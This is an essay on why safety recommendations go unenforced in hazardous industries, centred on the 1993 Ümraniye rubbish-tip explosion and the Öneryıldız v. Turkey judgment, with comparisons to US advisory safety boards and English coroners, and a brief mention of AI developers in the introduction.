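# Overruled Safety Recommendations: Why Safety Rules Go Unenforced in Hazardous Industries, and Whether AI Development Is the Same

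## From safety rule to repair: the steps and who controls them

An enforcement gap is the difference between what a safety rule requires and what anyone does about breaches of it. Such gaps can last for years after an expert has visited a site, recorded what is wrong and named the remedy, because nobody carries the remedy out. The European Court of Human Rights described one case in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). A methane explosion at the municipal rubbish tip in Ümraniye, a district of Istanbul, killed 39 people in April 1993, almost two years after a committee of experts had warned that the tip could explode.

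Lawyers and political scientists have written about the gap for more than a century, mostly as a problem in government. It now also concerns private companies, including the developers of the most capable AI models, where safety staff and outside testers look for dangers and executives decide what to do about them.

Some words need fixed meanings. An overseer is a body or person whose job is to find dangers and say what should happen next. A recommendation is an overseer's statement of what someone should repair or stop, and the recipient may lawfully decline it. An order differs in that disobeying it is unlawful and carries a penalty. The operator runs the hazardous activity. The implementing authority, often a city, province or state, has the legal power and duty to carry out the safety rule on the spot. (Sometimes the operator and the implementing authority are the same body. A city that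 runs its own rubbish tip has to enforce the rules on rubbish tips against itself.)

### The chain

Between a rule and a repair there are usually these steps:

1. A legislature or ministry makes a rule.
2. An inspector, or an expert whom a court or agency appoints, examines a site.
3. The inspector finds a danger.
4. The overseer recommends a remedy.
5. The implementing authority accepts the recommendation.
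6. The authority orders the operator to act or, if it runs the site itself, instructs its own departments and finds the money.
7. The operator does the repair.
8. If someone refuses, a court or regulator punishes the refusal.

The overseer controls the inspection, the finding and the recommendation. Somebody else controls the later steps, and most of what can go wrong with a known danger goes wrong there. A repair can happen without the last step, punishment, but the prospect of a penalty can give an authority more reason to accept the recommendation.

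This arrangement is common but not universal. Some inspectors can shut a site on the spot, which combines the recommendation, the acceptance and the order in a single act. Others, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), have no power to order an airline or a railway to change anything. The NTSB dates from 1967, and under a 1974 Act it investigates transport accidents, determines their probable causes, issues safety recommendations and evaluates how well other government agencies protect safety.

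Systems are designed this way partly because of expertise. Judging whether gas will build up inside a heap of waste takes an engineer, and few town councils employ one for the purpose, whereas a specialist body can serve a whole country. The NTSB's duty to evaluate other agencies suggests another reason to separate the specialist body from the regulator. If the specialist body also wrote and enforced the rules, it would be investigating its own work after every accident.

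Local knowledge supports the opposite view. An engineer can say that a tip should close, but the city knows where the lorries will go the next morning, and whether the alternative is a better tip or a roadside. Cost matters too, because repairs come out of somebody's budget, and an overseer that could spend other people's budgets without limit would have little reason to rank its demands.

Democratic accountability is another argument for giving a mayor control over enforcement, because voters can remove a mayor but generally can't remove an inspector. *Nullification, as Part of the Legal Process* takes this argument further. It rejects as discredited the theory that self-government is doomed once officers and citizens decide which laws to enforce, and it points out that local government does most criminal law enforcement in English-speaking countries. On that view, local choice about enforcement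 is how self-government operates. The argument has some merit, but it seems weaker for safety law than for, say, a ban on Sunday trading, because a decision can represent the local majority well and still endanger a local minority. A cheap rubbish tip benefits a whole city of voters, for example, while the people living underneath it may fill only a few streets.

### Pound's complaint

The best-known name for the gap comes from "Law in Books and Law in Action", a 1910 article by the American legal scholar Roscoe Pound. Lawyers now cite it more for its title than for its content, a point Decoux repeats in *Le droit des livres et le droit en pratique* when introducing a French translation of the article. Pound began with Tom Sawyer and Huckleberry Finn, who set out to dig a prisoner free with knives because prisoners in books do it that way. After hours of blisters, Tom picks up a pickaxe but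 keeps calling it a knife. Pound thought legal systems constantly do the same thing, keeping the official rule while quietly doing something else.

One of his examples, the questioning of suspects, shows that the gap between rule and practice was wider for the poor. According to the textbooks of his day, the law protected an accused person from judicial questioning before trial. In practice the police interrogated poor suspects, sometimes brutally, while a rich man suspected of breaking the antitrust laws had a lawyer and received the protection the textbooks described.

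Most of the article is about judges and their habits of thought, and only a page or so near the end deals with enforcement by officials. Yet Pound wrote there that defective administration was perhaps more directly to blame for the gap than any other cause. He cited labour law, which had public support and zealous advocates but still had little effect because the system for applying its statutes was weak. He listed conflicts between departments, layers of checks, and a decentralisation so extreme that a local jury or prosecutor could set a state law aside. But Pound also saw the case for local discretion. Elsewhere in the article he described the local jury as an effective check on a state that imposes its will on a reluctant community.

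Pound also noticed a gap that starts at the first step, because legislatures pass some statutes to please voters, without meaning anyone to apply them. An official who does not enforce such a statute is doing roughly what the legislature expected, and blaming the official overlooks that the legislature made the decision. Pound's remedy was to rewrite the law in books so that practice can conform to it, and to supply quick, cheap and effective means of applying it.

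### Three ways to overrule a recommendation

A recommendation counts as overruled when its recipient refuses it, contests it until it lapses, or does not act on it. The danger at the site remains in all three cases, but what an outsider can do differs a good deal between them.

Open refusal is the easiest to deal with. If the recipient explains why, the reasons are on the record, where the overseer can answer them and a legislator or a later court can test them.

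In a legal or procedural contest, the recipient asks a court to set the finding aside. The recipient may argue that the expert was wrong about the danger, but just as possibly that somebody failed to give proper notice or follow the right code, which can be true even when the danger is real. The recipient doesn't need to win, either. If the repair waits for the case, a case that drags on or that both sides eventually drop leaves the site unrepaired, just as a win would.

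Silence is the easiest response for the recipient. It includes leaving the letter unanswered and also politely accepting the recommendation but never doing the work. Nobody may ever have decided against the repair, so there may be no decision to appeal or explain. A deadline for replying helps a little because it sets the date when silence becomes a failure to act.

Two other failures cause the same casualties but need different remedies. The first is a missing rule. *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), an article in the journal *Administration & Society*, defines implementation as beginning only after a legislature has passed the law and committed the funds, or a court has issued a ruling and decree. Before that there is nothing to implement. Taken strictly, this means that implementation hasn't begun for an unfunded safety rule, and many safety rules are unfunded. The second failure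 is an undetected danger, where the rule exists but no inspector has found the breach. Giving the overseer more power would not help in that case, but more inspectors might.

In principle, the documents on file show which step failed. If there is no rule, the failure is legislative. A rule without a finding points to a failure of inspection, and a rule with both a finding and a recommendation points to a failure by whoever received the recommendation. In practice, the documents can't always separate these cases, because an authority that fears a finding can deprive the inspectorate of the resources to make it. The records then look the same whether someone avoided learning about the danger or nobody knew about it.

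### Sometimes the refusal is right

Overruling a safety recommendation can be justified, because overseers make mistakes and don't pay for the repairs they recommend. A long dispute over small children on aircraft shows how hard it can be to tell a bad refusal from a good one.

US rules require every aircraft occupant to have their own restraint, except children under two. In May 1995 the NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, require child seats for them. The FAA proposed an education campaign instead. Drawing on a 1995 report to Congress, it argued that if parents had to buy a ticket for the child, some families would drive, which is more dangerous than flying, and the requirement would therefore increase total deaths.

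The refusal was right if requiring child seats would cause more deaths on the road than it prevented in the air. That depends on how many families would drive instead of fly, which is hard to estimate. The NTSB objected to the FAA's projections of costs, lost revenue and diverted passengers, and in October 1995 it classified the FAA's reply as "Open-Unacceptable Response". NTSB staff later examined past episodes in which travellers were known to have switched from flying to driving, without contesting the FAA's assumptions. The matter was still unsettled in December 2010, when the NTSB held a forum on it. AeroSafety World (2011) reported that campaigners for and against a requirement mostly repeated their old positions there, though both camps wanted airlines to promote voluntary use of the seats while the exemption lasted.

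The NTSB was asking for a new rule, so this dispute sat at the top of the chain. In the middle of the chain, where an authority declines to apply an existing rule, it is still true that a count of refused recommendations is not a count of errors. The FAA's refusal included a claim that somebody could check, whereas an authority that overrules a recommendation by silence gives nobody anything to check. But where a rule already exists, its makers have presumably weighed the cost of compliance, so an authority that refuses on grounds of cost is reopening a question it may not be entitled to reopen.

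### Why many likely steps make an unlikely repair

The repair can fail even if nobody in the chain is hostile to it. This idea owes much to *Implementation* (Wildavsky and Pressman, 1973), a study of how the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, tried to create jobs for the long-term unemployed in Oakland, California. The book's argument is that a programme needs the consent of many parties in turn, and even if each is likely to consent, it may be unlikely that all of them will.

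Take a dangerous site that an inspector has just visited. Five things still have to happen: the inspector finds the danger, the overseer recommends a remedy, the authority accepts it, the authority gives the order, and the operator does the work. Suppose each succeeds nine times in ten. Then the chance of a repair is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.9^5 \approx 0.59,$$

or about 59%. Some 41 dangerous sites in every hundred stay dangerous, although everyone involved has a success rate that would look respectable in an annual report. Add two more consents of the same quality and the chance drops below one half. Even if each party came through 99 times in 100, the odds would fall below even at the 69th consent.

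The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that whether one party does its part has no bearing on whether the next one does. That's often false. Suppose the only cause of failure is an empty treasury, so that one city in ten fails at every step and the other nine complete them all. Each step still succeeds nine times in ten, but the chance of a repair is now 90%. Failures can also fall on different sites. A mayor might accept recommendations freely because no money will ever follow, so that the sites that get past acceptance are the ones that stall later. If no two failures ever fall on the same site, the five failure rates add up to 50%, which leaves a 50% chance of a repair. Five steps that each succeed nine times in ten can therefore give any chance of a repair from 50% to 90%, and the 59% figure assumes independence.

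Asking again also improves the odds: if every party gets a second request after a failure, and that request has a fresh nine-in-ten chance, each step succeeds 99 times in 100 and the whole chain about 95 times in 100. This estimate is probably too optimistic for safety work, because a council that refused in March for lack of money will tend to refuse in June for the same reason, and people are still living beside the tip during those months.

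Shortening the chain helps more reliably. If the inspector could issue the order directly, only the finding, the order and the repair would remain. With a 0.9 chance of success at each of these three steps, the chance of a repair is about 73%. This is the simplest argument for giving overseers the power to issue orders. The drawback is that the step removed is also where someone could catch a mistaken recommendation.

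In real chains, some steps fail much more often than others, and this matters more than the number of steps. If four steps each succeed 99% of the time and recommendations are accepted 50% of the time, the chance of a repair is about 48%. Perfecting one of the four reliable steps barely changes that, but raising acceptance to 60% increases it to about 58%. So if a city council ignores its inspectors, for instance, training better ones would do almost nothing to get more repairs made.

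*Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) re-examined the original model and concluded that its result depended on its assumptions and computations, that its probabilities had no empirical basis, and that it fitted only one special case of how programmes are carried out. The same objections apply to the nine-in-ten figure above, which is illustrative and not measured at any inspectorate. Safety enforcement is fairly close to the special case, though, at least where an operator won't act without an order and one missing consent leaves the danger in place. The model fits worst where the operator reads the inspector's report and fixes the fault that week, without needing anyone's acceptance or order.

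## The Ümraniye rubbish tip: a recommendation refused, 39 deaths and a judgment

At Ümraniye the first steps of the chain went quickly. Turkey published detailed rules on rubbish tips on 14 March 1991. Experts found 54 days later that the tip broke those rules and could explode. A national office then recommended a remedy, but nobody carried it out. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights described what happened next in its judgment of 30 November 2004.

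### How people came to live below the tip

Four Istanbul districts, including Ümraniye, had used the site since 1972. It covered about 35 hectares of a slope above a valley, on forestry land that the city council had the right to use for 99 years. When dumping began, the nearest built-up area was about 3.5 km away. Migrants from other parts of Turkey then built houses around the tip without permission. One of them, Maşallah Öneryıldız, a former village guard from the south-east, built his house in 1988 and lived there with twelve close relatives.

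The settlement around the tip was illegal, and a law of 1966 obliged the authorities to demolish any new illegal building immediately, without waiting for a formal decision. But the national legislature also passed more than eighteen amnesty laws to regularise such settlements, and researchers mentioned in paragraph 53 of the judgment believed that the purpose was to win the residents' votes. The demolition rule had come close to what Pound described, a statute that its makers don't expect anyone to apply. Meanwhile, the authorities taxed the residents and sold them services. Two neighbours of the tip had tax papers going back to 1977, and in August 1989 the city's water authority ordered a meter for their house.

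Those two neighbours also helped stop the first attempt to deal with the site. In December 1989 Ümraniye District Council began heaping earth and refuse on land around the slums to redevelop the tip. Eleven days later the neighbours sued over damage to their plantations. The district's mayor, Şinasi Öktem, later told investigators that the work had stopped at the neighbours' request. The neighbours won their case in May 1991 but lost on the rehearing in October 1992. It isn't clear that the work would have helped. Öneryıldız's lawyer told the European Court that covering the waste with earth was ill-advised and that the tip had needed ventilation shafts.

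### The warning and what the councils did with it

The Regulations on Solid-Waste Control of March 1991 banned new tips within 1,000 metres of housing and banned new housing around the edge of a working tip. Rotting waste gives off methane, which can explode when it makes up 5% to 15% of the air. Regulation 27 required a network of vertical and horizontal drains to collect the gas so that the operator could release it safely or use it to produce energy.

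By law, district councils had to organise the use of rubbish tips and prevent harm from them, while city councils had to choose the sites, issue the permits and provide treatment systems. At Ümraniye, each council therefore pointed to a legal duty of the other.

On 9 April 1991 Ümraniye District Council asked a local court to appoint experts to check the tip against the new rules. The district also wanted evidence for a damages suit it was preparing against the city council and the other three districts. The experts (a professor of environmental engineering, a land registry official and a forensic doctor) reported on 7 May. They found houses fifty metres from the waste, with no fence between them. They warned that the tip had "no means of preventing an explosion of the methane" and added a prayer because the houses were so close (paragraph 13).

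The report reached all four councils on 27 May. Between 3 and 9 June the city council and the Kadıköy and Üsküdar district councils asked the court to set it aside. Their lawyers argued only that the report had breached the Code of Civil Procedure because Ümraniye had obtained it without their knowledge. The complaint may have been fair, since Ümraniye meant to use the report against them, but it was irrelevant to whether the tip would explode. The lawyers reserved the right to file fuller arguments but never filed any, so the case ended without a ruling.

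The Prime Minister's Environment Office heard about the report on 18 June 1991. It wrote to the governor of Istanbul, the city council and Ümraniye District Council, asking them to carry out the measures in the regulations, including the gas drains, and to tell it the outcome. The letter was only a recommendation, although the regulations were binding. As quoted in paragraph 15, it contained no deadline or threat of a penalty.

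The city council's response to the recommendation looks more like a legal challenge that lapsed, followed by inaction, than an open refusal with reasons. The city's lawyers had attacked the experts' report nine days before the Environment Office heard of it. The judgment records no written reply to the office, and the council's next recorded step came more than a year later. Even so, the inspector whom the Ministry of the Interior appointed after the disaster concluded that the council had refused to comply, and he held Nurettin Sözen, the mayor of Istanbul, personally at fault. The European Court likewise wrote in paragraph 102 that the council "opposed" the recommendation.

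On 27 August 1992 Öktem asked a court to stop the dumping, close the tip and order redress for his district. The city council opposed the request that November. While the case was pending, Ümraniye told the mayor of Istanbul that it would allow no more dumping from 15 May 1993.

The methane exploded on 28 April, seventeen days before that date. A landslide of refuse buried about ten houses and killed 39 people. Nine of them were from Öneryıldız's household: his wife, his partner and seven of his children. Even if the dumping had ended before the explosion, the houses would probably not have been safe without gas drains, because the waste already in the heap would have kept rotting and giving off methane.

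### Blame in eighths

Three professors of civil engineering, whom the public prosecutor had appointed, divided liability for the accident on 18 May 1993:

| Party | Share | The experts' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Istanbul City Council | 2/8 | Did not act early enough on technical problems dating from 1970, or offer the districts another site |
| Ümraniye District Council | 2/8 | Left no 1,000-metre buffer zone, attracted illegal housing and did nothing to prevent it |
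| Residents | 2/8 | Endangered their families by settling near a mountain of waste |
| Ministry of the Environment | 1/8 | Did not monitor the tip effectively |
| National government | 1/8 | Encouraged such settlements through amnesties and property titles |

The judgment doesn't explain how these fractions were calculated, and it is hard to see how they could have been. They are still useful as a rough ranking of responsibility by people who had seen the site. Kadıköy and Üsküdar, which had used the tip and tried to get rid of the 1991 report, received no share. Ümraniye received as much as the city, although it had commissioned the warning and gone to court to close the tip.

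A month after the explosion, Ümraniye district council said of the disaster in a press statement, "We knew it and were expecting it". It complained that it had spent four years appealing to everyone it could to have the tip removed. But the people who most needed the warning lived in its own district. The government told the European Court that the council had tried to persuade residents to move, but the Court found in paragraph 108 that the government had not shown that anyone gave them information that would let them judge the risk.

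### The defence and the Court's answer

The city had a serious argument for keeping the tip open. By Ümraniye's own account it was the only one on the Anatolian side of Istanbul, so closing it in 1992 would have left several districts with no obvious place to send their rubbish. The city had also put replacement sites out to tender and hired an American firm to plan them. By February 1993 it had designs for both sides of the city, with completion due that year. Sözen later told the court at his trial that none of Turkey's 2,000 tips had been renovated, and that nobody could fully redevelop this one while lorries were still arriving. If his figure was right, the failure he was blamed for was normal across the country.

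Before the European Court, the government also argued that its critics expected it to remove thousands of people from their homes and to move, overnight, a tip that had operated for more than twenty years. It said that such work takes years of planning and investment, that the residents were known to resist it, and that they had chosen to build illegally beside an obvious hazard. It added that the councils had disputed the 1991 report and that no Turkish court had ever treated it as evidence. The government warned that if the state were liable here, simply living near an airport or a nuclear power station might count as a violation of the right to life.

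These are good arguments against closing the tip at once or clearing the settlement, but much weaker ones against installing gas drains. Paragraph 58 describes the method recommended in European countries, which pumps the gas out while a site continues to operate. Istanbul could have installed the drains without first finding another tip or moving any families.

The European Court of Human Rights decided this part of the case largely on that basis. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the Court reads it as imposing a positive obligation on the state to protect people as well as a duty not to kill them. The Court began by noting, in paragraph 97, that Turkey had safety rules for both tips and slum areas, so the failure was not a lack of rules. It held in paragraph 101 that the departments in charge could not have been unaware of the methane risk,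 and that several authorities had the experts' report by 27 May 1991 at the latest.

The judges gave little weight to the attempts to set the report aside, calling them "more indicative of a conflict of powers between different authorities, or indeed delaying tactics" (paragraph 99). They didn't need to choose between those explanations, because no court had declared the report invalid and every later investigation had confirmed it. This reasoning matters for other safety disputes because it means that filing an objection did not suspend the duty to act.

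The Court accepted in paragraph 107 that it should not choose Istanbul's housing policy or impose an impossible burden on the authorities. But it thought that a gas-extraction system, installed in time, "could have been an effective measure" without taking an excessive share of the state's resources. The wording is cautious, and the judgment contains no estimate of what the system would have cost or how long it would have taken to install across the 35-hectare site. Still, Turkey's own regulations required such a system, and the government, which was best placed to show that it was unaffordable, argued mostly about the cost of larger projects. The local council installed air ducts after the disaster.

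The residents' choice to live there did not help the government's case either, because the state had encouraged the settlement. The authorities had left Öneryıldız undisturbed for five years in a house they could have demolished at any time, and had charged him council tax. The amnesties had also made it impossible to predict whether officials would apply the demolition law.

The Court concluded in paragraph 109 that the authorities had opened and run the tip in breach of technical standards, and that there was "no coherent supervisory system" to make those responsible protect the public and cooperate. All seventeen judges agreed that Turkey had violated the right to life, protected by Article 2, by failing to prevent the deaths. In 2002 the smaller Chamber that first heard the case had found a violation of Article 2 by five votes to two.

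### Two mayors and a fine of 9.70 euros

The Turkish investigation started well. The Ministry of the Interior opened an inquiry the day after the explosion, and the prosecutor visited the site a day later. In his order of 21 May 1993 he named two possible offences: negligence in public duties, which carried three months to one year in prison, and negligent homicide, which carried four to ten years where more than one person had died.

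He could not bring either charge himself, because under a 1914 law a local administrative council decided whether to prosecute civil servants for acts in office. In July 1993 a majority of the council for Istanbul province voted to send Sözen and Öktem to trial, but only for negligence in their duties. The administrative bodies dropped the accusations against the Ministry of the Environment and the national government. The European Court said it could not understand why, and the Turkish government never tried to explain.

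The mayors' appeal took until January 1995. At the trial Öktem argued that the buried houses were built before he took office, that forestry officials were responsible for preventing illegal building, and that his council lacked the staff to demolish anything. The court convicted both mayors on 4 April 1996. Its judges compared them to someone who shoots into a crowd and then denies meaning to kill. They also wrote that the residents had made the main error and had died because of their own recklessness.

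The sentence was the minimum, three months in prison and a fine of 160,000 liras. The judges converted the prison term into a further fine, bringing the total to 610,000 liras, or about 9.70 euros, and then suspended it. (Ninety days at the lowest legal rate of 5,000 liras a day comes to 450,000, so the total appears to be the amount for each mayor.)

The prosecutor's file also listed the slum residents as suspects in the more serious offence of negligent homicide. Among them was Öneryıldız, who had lost nine relatives. That case stayed open until it became time-barred on 28 April 2003, exactly ten years after the explosion. No official was ever tried for negligent homicide. Apparently nobody told Öneryıldız about the mayors' trial.

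The European Court of Human Rights praised the speed of the investigation and accepted that it had identified the people responsible. But the Court objected that the trial dealt only with whether the mayors had neglected their duties, without deciding whether they were responsible for the deaths, and ended in "derisory fines" (paragraphs 116 and 117). By sixteen votes to one, it found a second violation of Article 2 because criminal law had not adequately protected life or deterred similar conduct.

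Judge Türmen, the only dissenter on this point, thought it contradictory to approve of an investigation and then find fault with the verdict based on it. He argued that the Turkish judges had weighed the negligence of both the mayors and Öneryıldız, and that the choice of offence was theirs to make. He also cited an earlier case in which a gynaecologist knew that a birth was high-risk but did not attend it. The Court had not insisted on a criminal-law remedy in that case, and he saw no real difference in the degree of negligence between the two cases.

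The comparison is difficult for the majority, since the doctor also knew about a specific risk. But the Ümraniye authorities had created the danger and maintained it for almost two years after a written warning, although they had legal powers to reduce it. Türmen's argument about the limits of an international court's role is stronger. The majority said that it was not deciding individual guilt, but by criticising the charge and the sentence it came close to telling a national court what it should have decided.

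### Compensation that nobody paid

In September 1993 Öneryıldız claimed compensation from the two councils and two ministries. Ümraniye's mayor and the environment minister rejected his claim, and the other two authorities did not reply. He sued, and in November 1995 an Istanbul court awarded him and his three surviving sons 100 million liras (then about 2,077 euros) for their suffering and 10 million liras (about 208 euros) for lost household goods. The court excluded electrical appliances because it accepted the authorities' assertion that the houses had no electricity, although the two neighbours who sued in 1989 had metered electricity bills.

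The proceedings lasted four years, eleven months and ten days, and the authorities had still not paid when the European Court gave judgment in 2004. The delay mattered more because the Turkish court had added no default interest to the main award of 100 million liras. That award was worth only about 113 euros at the exchange rate the European Court used for March 2001.

Türmen objected that Öneryıldız had never asked for the money and that the authorities could not pay someone whose bank account they didn't know. The majority replied that after such a delay he did not have to take further steps to enforce the award. The court held, by fifteen votes to two on each point, that Turkey had denied him an effective remedy for the deaths and for the loss of his property.

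On the property claim, fifteen judges held that the state's long tolerance of the house had given Öneryıldız an interest in it that the Convention protects, even though he had built it illegally on public land. Judges Mularoni and Türmen disagreed, though Mularoni agreed with the majority on every point about the right to life. She asked whether owners of illegal seaside villas and hotels could now make the same claim after five years of official inaction, and warned that a new administration would find it harder to enforce planning law after a lax one. Her worry applies to safety enforcement generally, because if tolerance creates rights, each year of non-enforcement makes later enforcement harder. But rejecting the claim would have let the authorities tax the house for years and then deny that Öneryıldız had any interest in it to protect.

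For the deaths and lost property, the Court ordered Turkey to pay Öneryıldız 45,250 euros and 2,000 US dollars, and each of his three surviving sons 33,750 euros. It also awarded 16,000 euros in legal costs, minus the legal aid he had already received. It awarded nothing for the house itself, because the city had sold him a subsidised flat on easy terms, and the money he made from letting it and agreeing to sell it covered the loss. Nothing in the judgment required the city council to reimburse the state.

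### Eighteen years to close the file

The Committee of Ministers, made up of government representatives, supervises whether states carry out the Court's judgments. According to the Council of Europe's *Environment* (2020), a factsheet on measures that states have reported, works at the site finished between 1993 and 1996, before the judgment, and the area is now safe. Turkey also adopted new rules on waste storage in 2010, on environmental impact assessment in 2014 and on waste management in 2015. A storage site now needs a permit and a licence, and officials must inspect it regularly and can fine its operator or suspend its activities.

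Powers to fine and suspend go further than the Environment Office's 1991 letter. But Turkey already had detailed rules when the tip exploded, so new rules are weak evidence that enforcement has improved. The factsheet gives no figures for inspections, fines or suspensions.

The Committee of Ministers closed the case on 14 December 2022, a little over eighteen years after the judgment, with the resolution *Case of Öneryıldız against Turkey* (2022). The Committee said it was satisfied that Turkey had taken all the required measures. It also noted that it was still examining two of the problems in other groups of cases: Turkish courts did not hold officials fully accountable for fatal accidents, and public bodies did not pay compensation that courts had ordered.

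## Overseers that can only advise

When Turkey's Environment Office wrote about the Ümraniye tip in June 1991, it set no deadline for a reply, and nobody had to explain why the gas drains were never installed. Some legal systems impose a "reply or explain" duty on the recipients of such letters. Recipients may still refuse to act, but they break the law if they don't reply with reasons by a fixed date.

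### Four versions of the duty

Congress wrote the most elaborate version for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which it set up in 1988 to advise the Energy Secretary on safety at the department's nuclear weapons sites. Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Board recommendations* (2023), a recommendation goes through these steps:

1. The Board sends the Secretary a draft at least 30 days before the final version, and the Secretary may comment on it.
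2. The Board sends the final recommendation, publishes it and invites public comment.
3. Within 45 days of publication, the Secretary accepts or rejects it, in whole or in part, and publishes the answer. The Board can allow up to 45 days more.
4. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the Board must reaffirm the recommendation or revise it.
5. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasoning and report it to six congressional committees.
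6. For whatever the Secretary accepts, a plan is due within 90 days, and the work must be complete a year after that. A Secretary who misses the one-year date must tell Congress why, and when the work will finish.

The fourth step is unusual because a Secretary who rejects a recommendation must hear from the Board again before rejecting it a second time, and must then send reasons to the committees that control the department's money. After that, the Board can do little except list the problem in the annual report that the U.S. Code requires it to send to Congress. If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat, the President makes the decision instead of the Secretary.

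Even after accepting a recommendation, the Secretary can decline to carry it out by determining that the budget makes the work impracticable or that the work would interfere with the annual requirements for the weapons stockpile. The Secretary then reports to the President and Congress but doesn't need their consent.

The process is slow even without a refusal. If everyone uses the full time allowed and nobody gets an extension, the repair is due 45 + 90 + 365 = 500 days after the Board publishes its recommendation. The Ümraniye tip exploded 680 days after the Environment Office heard of the experts' report, so a repair on this timetable would have been due about six months before the explosion.

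Congress gave the Board binding power over information. Under the U.S. Code's *Powers of Board*, it can set reporting requirements that the Secretary must follow. It can demand a report on a faulty ventilation system, for example, but can't order the repair. Since 2019 the Secretary has also had to give the Board prompt access to sites, regardless of the hazard category the department has assigned them.

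The Transportation Secretary, whose department includes the FAA, has a lighter duty towards the NTSB. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary has 90 days to say whether the department will start procedures to adopt all or part of a recommendation, or refuse it. The Secretary must propose a timetable for anything the department plans to adopt and give detailed reasons for anything it refuses. Since a 2024 amendment, the NTSB has had to publish each recommendation and response in a free online database. The Secretary also reports to Congress every year on unfinished and refused recommendations about airlines, and has to explain any missed deadlines. But the Secretary chooses the timetable, and the law requires no further exchange with the NTSB after a refusal.

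The NTSB also writes to manufacturers, airlines and others, whom this section of the law doesn't cover. It asks them to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent.

Congress created the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) in 1990 to investigate serious chemical accidents, modeling it on the NTSB. The statute, reproduced in CSB's *Legislative Authority*, requires the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Labor Secretary, whose department includes the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), to respond to the board's recommendations within 180 days. An official who refuses a recommendation, or departs from a timetable the CSB included in it, must give reasons. Chemical companies have no such duty, although the CSB sends them many of its recommendations.

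Coroners in England and Wales cover a much wider field, investigating violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths one at a time. A coroner who learns of a continuing risk to life, and thinks someone should act on it, must under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 send a report to whoever may have the power to do so. These "prevention of future deaths" reports may go to a hospital, a prison, a minister or a private firm. Regulations from 2013 give recipients 56 days to set out what they have done or will do, with a timetable, or to explain why they propose no action. The coroner usually leaves the choice of remedy to the recipient, who presumably knows more about it.

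| Overseer | Who must reply | By when | Who may refuse | What follows refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Energy Secretary | 45 days, or up to 90 if the Board agrees | The Secretary, or the President if the threat is imminent or severe | The Board reaffirms or revises; the Secretary decides again within 30 days and sends reasons to Congress |
| NTSB | Transportation Secretary | 90 days | The Secretary and any other recipient | The Secretary's reasons go into a public database; airline refusals also go into a yearly report to Congress |
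| CSB | Head of the EPA; Labor Secretary | 180 days | Both officials and any other recipient | The official gives written reasons; the CSB keeps pressing or closes the file |
| Coroners in England and Wales | Anyone who receives a report | 56 days, unless the coroner extends it | Any recipient | The explanation goes to the coroner and the Chief Coroner; the coroner can't order action |

Missing a deadline seldom leads to a penalty. In September 2002 the CSB asked OSHA for stricter rules on chemicals that can react violently. OSHA had 180 days to respond but had still not done so by 4 April 2003, about two weeks after the deadline. EHS Today's *OSHA Misses Reactive Chemical Deadline* (2003) described this as a violation of the statute and predicted no penalty.

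### What a closure rate counts

By 30 September 2025, the CSB had issued 1,025 recommendations and closed 902 of them, or 88%, according to its *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026). A later CSB count, 932 closed out of 1,061, is also 88%.

The CSB can also close a recommendation that nobody has carried out. Under the definitions in its *FAQ Categories*, the Board does this when the recipient has refused or never answered and further talk seems pointless, when the plant has burned down and nobody has rebuilt it, or when the recipient persuades the Board that the recommendation was mistaken.

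The CSB's *Recommendations Statistics* for January 2017 lists 788 recommendations, of which the Board had closed 599, or 76%. In 523 of the closed cases, the recipient had done what the Board asked, an acceptable alternative, or more. That is 66% of all recommendations, ten percentage points below the closure rate. Of the other closed recommendations, 44 no longer applied, the Board had reconsidered or replaced 9, and only 23 had closed because the recipient's action was unacceptable or the recipient did not respond.

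The Board recorded only 23 refusals out of 788 recommendations, which is surprisingly few for a body that can't compel anyone. That count probably understates how often recipients refuse, because the Board uses the category only after it gives up. Another 17 recommendations were open with an unacceptable response, and 120 were waiting for a response or for the Board to evaluate one. Still, recipients carried out about two-thirds of the recommendations, which is a respectable result for advice and counts against the view that they simply ignore advisory bodies. The result is less impressive if the requests were easy, and the completion rate doesn't show whether they were. A body can get a high rate by recommending things that people were going to do anyway.

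The equivalent figure for coroners measures an earlier step, whether the recipient replied at all. *Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines* (France, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) examined coroners' reports on medicine-related deaths from 2013 to 2022. Of the 1,245 responses due, 630 (51%) were missing from the judiciary's website. Some recipients may have sent replies that were never published, so the true non-response rate is probably lower. A published reply may only explain why the recipient will do nothing, which is lawful but doesn't fix the problem.

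These rates exclude the time before a recommendation is issued. The four investigations the CSB finished in its 2025 financial year took an average of 409 days from first deployment to final report, with a range of 365 to 465. If a regulator then takes its full 180 days to reply, about nineteen months will have passed since the investigators arrived, before anyone has begun to write a rule.

### Accepted and still undone

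Part of the problem is that a Transportation Secretary who accepts an NTSB recommendation promises only to carry out procedures towards adopting it. For a new regulation, those procedures include drafting it, consulting on it and defending its costs. The Secretary can accept a recommendation in good faith and leave office before the regulation is issued.

In July 2013 the CSB voted unanimously that OSHA's response to seven of its recommendations was unacceptable, Safety and Health Magazine reported. The recommendations included standards for combustible dust and fuel gas, and wider coverage for storage tanks. Several members of the public at the meeting supported the vote, but many asked the board to consider the political and rulemaking obstacles OSHA faced. That was a fair request, because even a regulator that fully agrees with a recommendation can't issue the rule if it lacks the staff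 to write it or if the process stalls higher up.

An overseer and the agency it advises may also disagree about what was recommended. At a hearing after a fertiliser plant exploded in West, Texas, in April 2013, Senator Barbara Boxer pressed an EPA official, Barry Breen, about recommendations that the CSB had made in 2002. The CSB's chair had told the hearing that the EPA ought to look at storing reactive chemicals in non-combustible bins. According to Safety and Health Magazine's *Sen. Boxer knocks EPA's actions on CSB recommendations*, Breen essentially answered that his agency had interpreted the recommendations differently. An agency can then believe that it has complied while the overseer believes that nothing has happened, and in this case the question was still open after eleven years.

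Recipients can also stop following a recommendation after they have carried it out. A company might train its operators, satisfy the overseer, and then drop the training when a new manager arrives. The CSB periodically surveys major closed recommendations to see whether recipients are still following them, according to its *Recommendation Statuses*.

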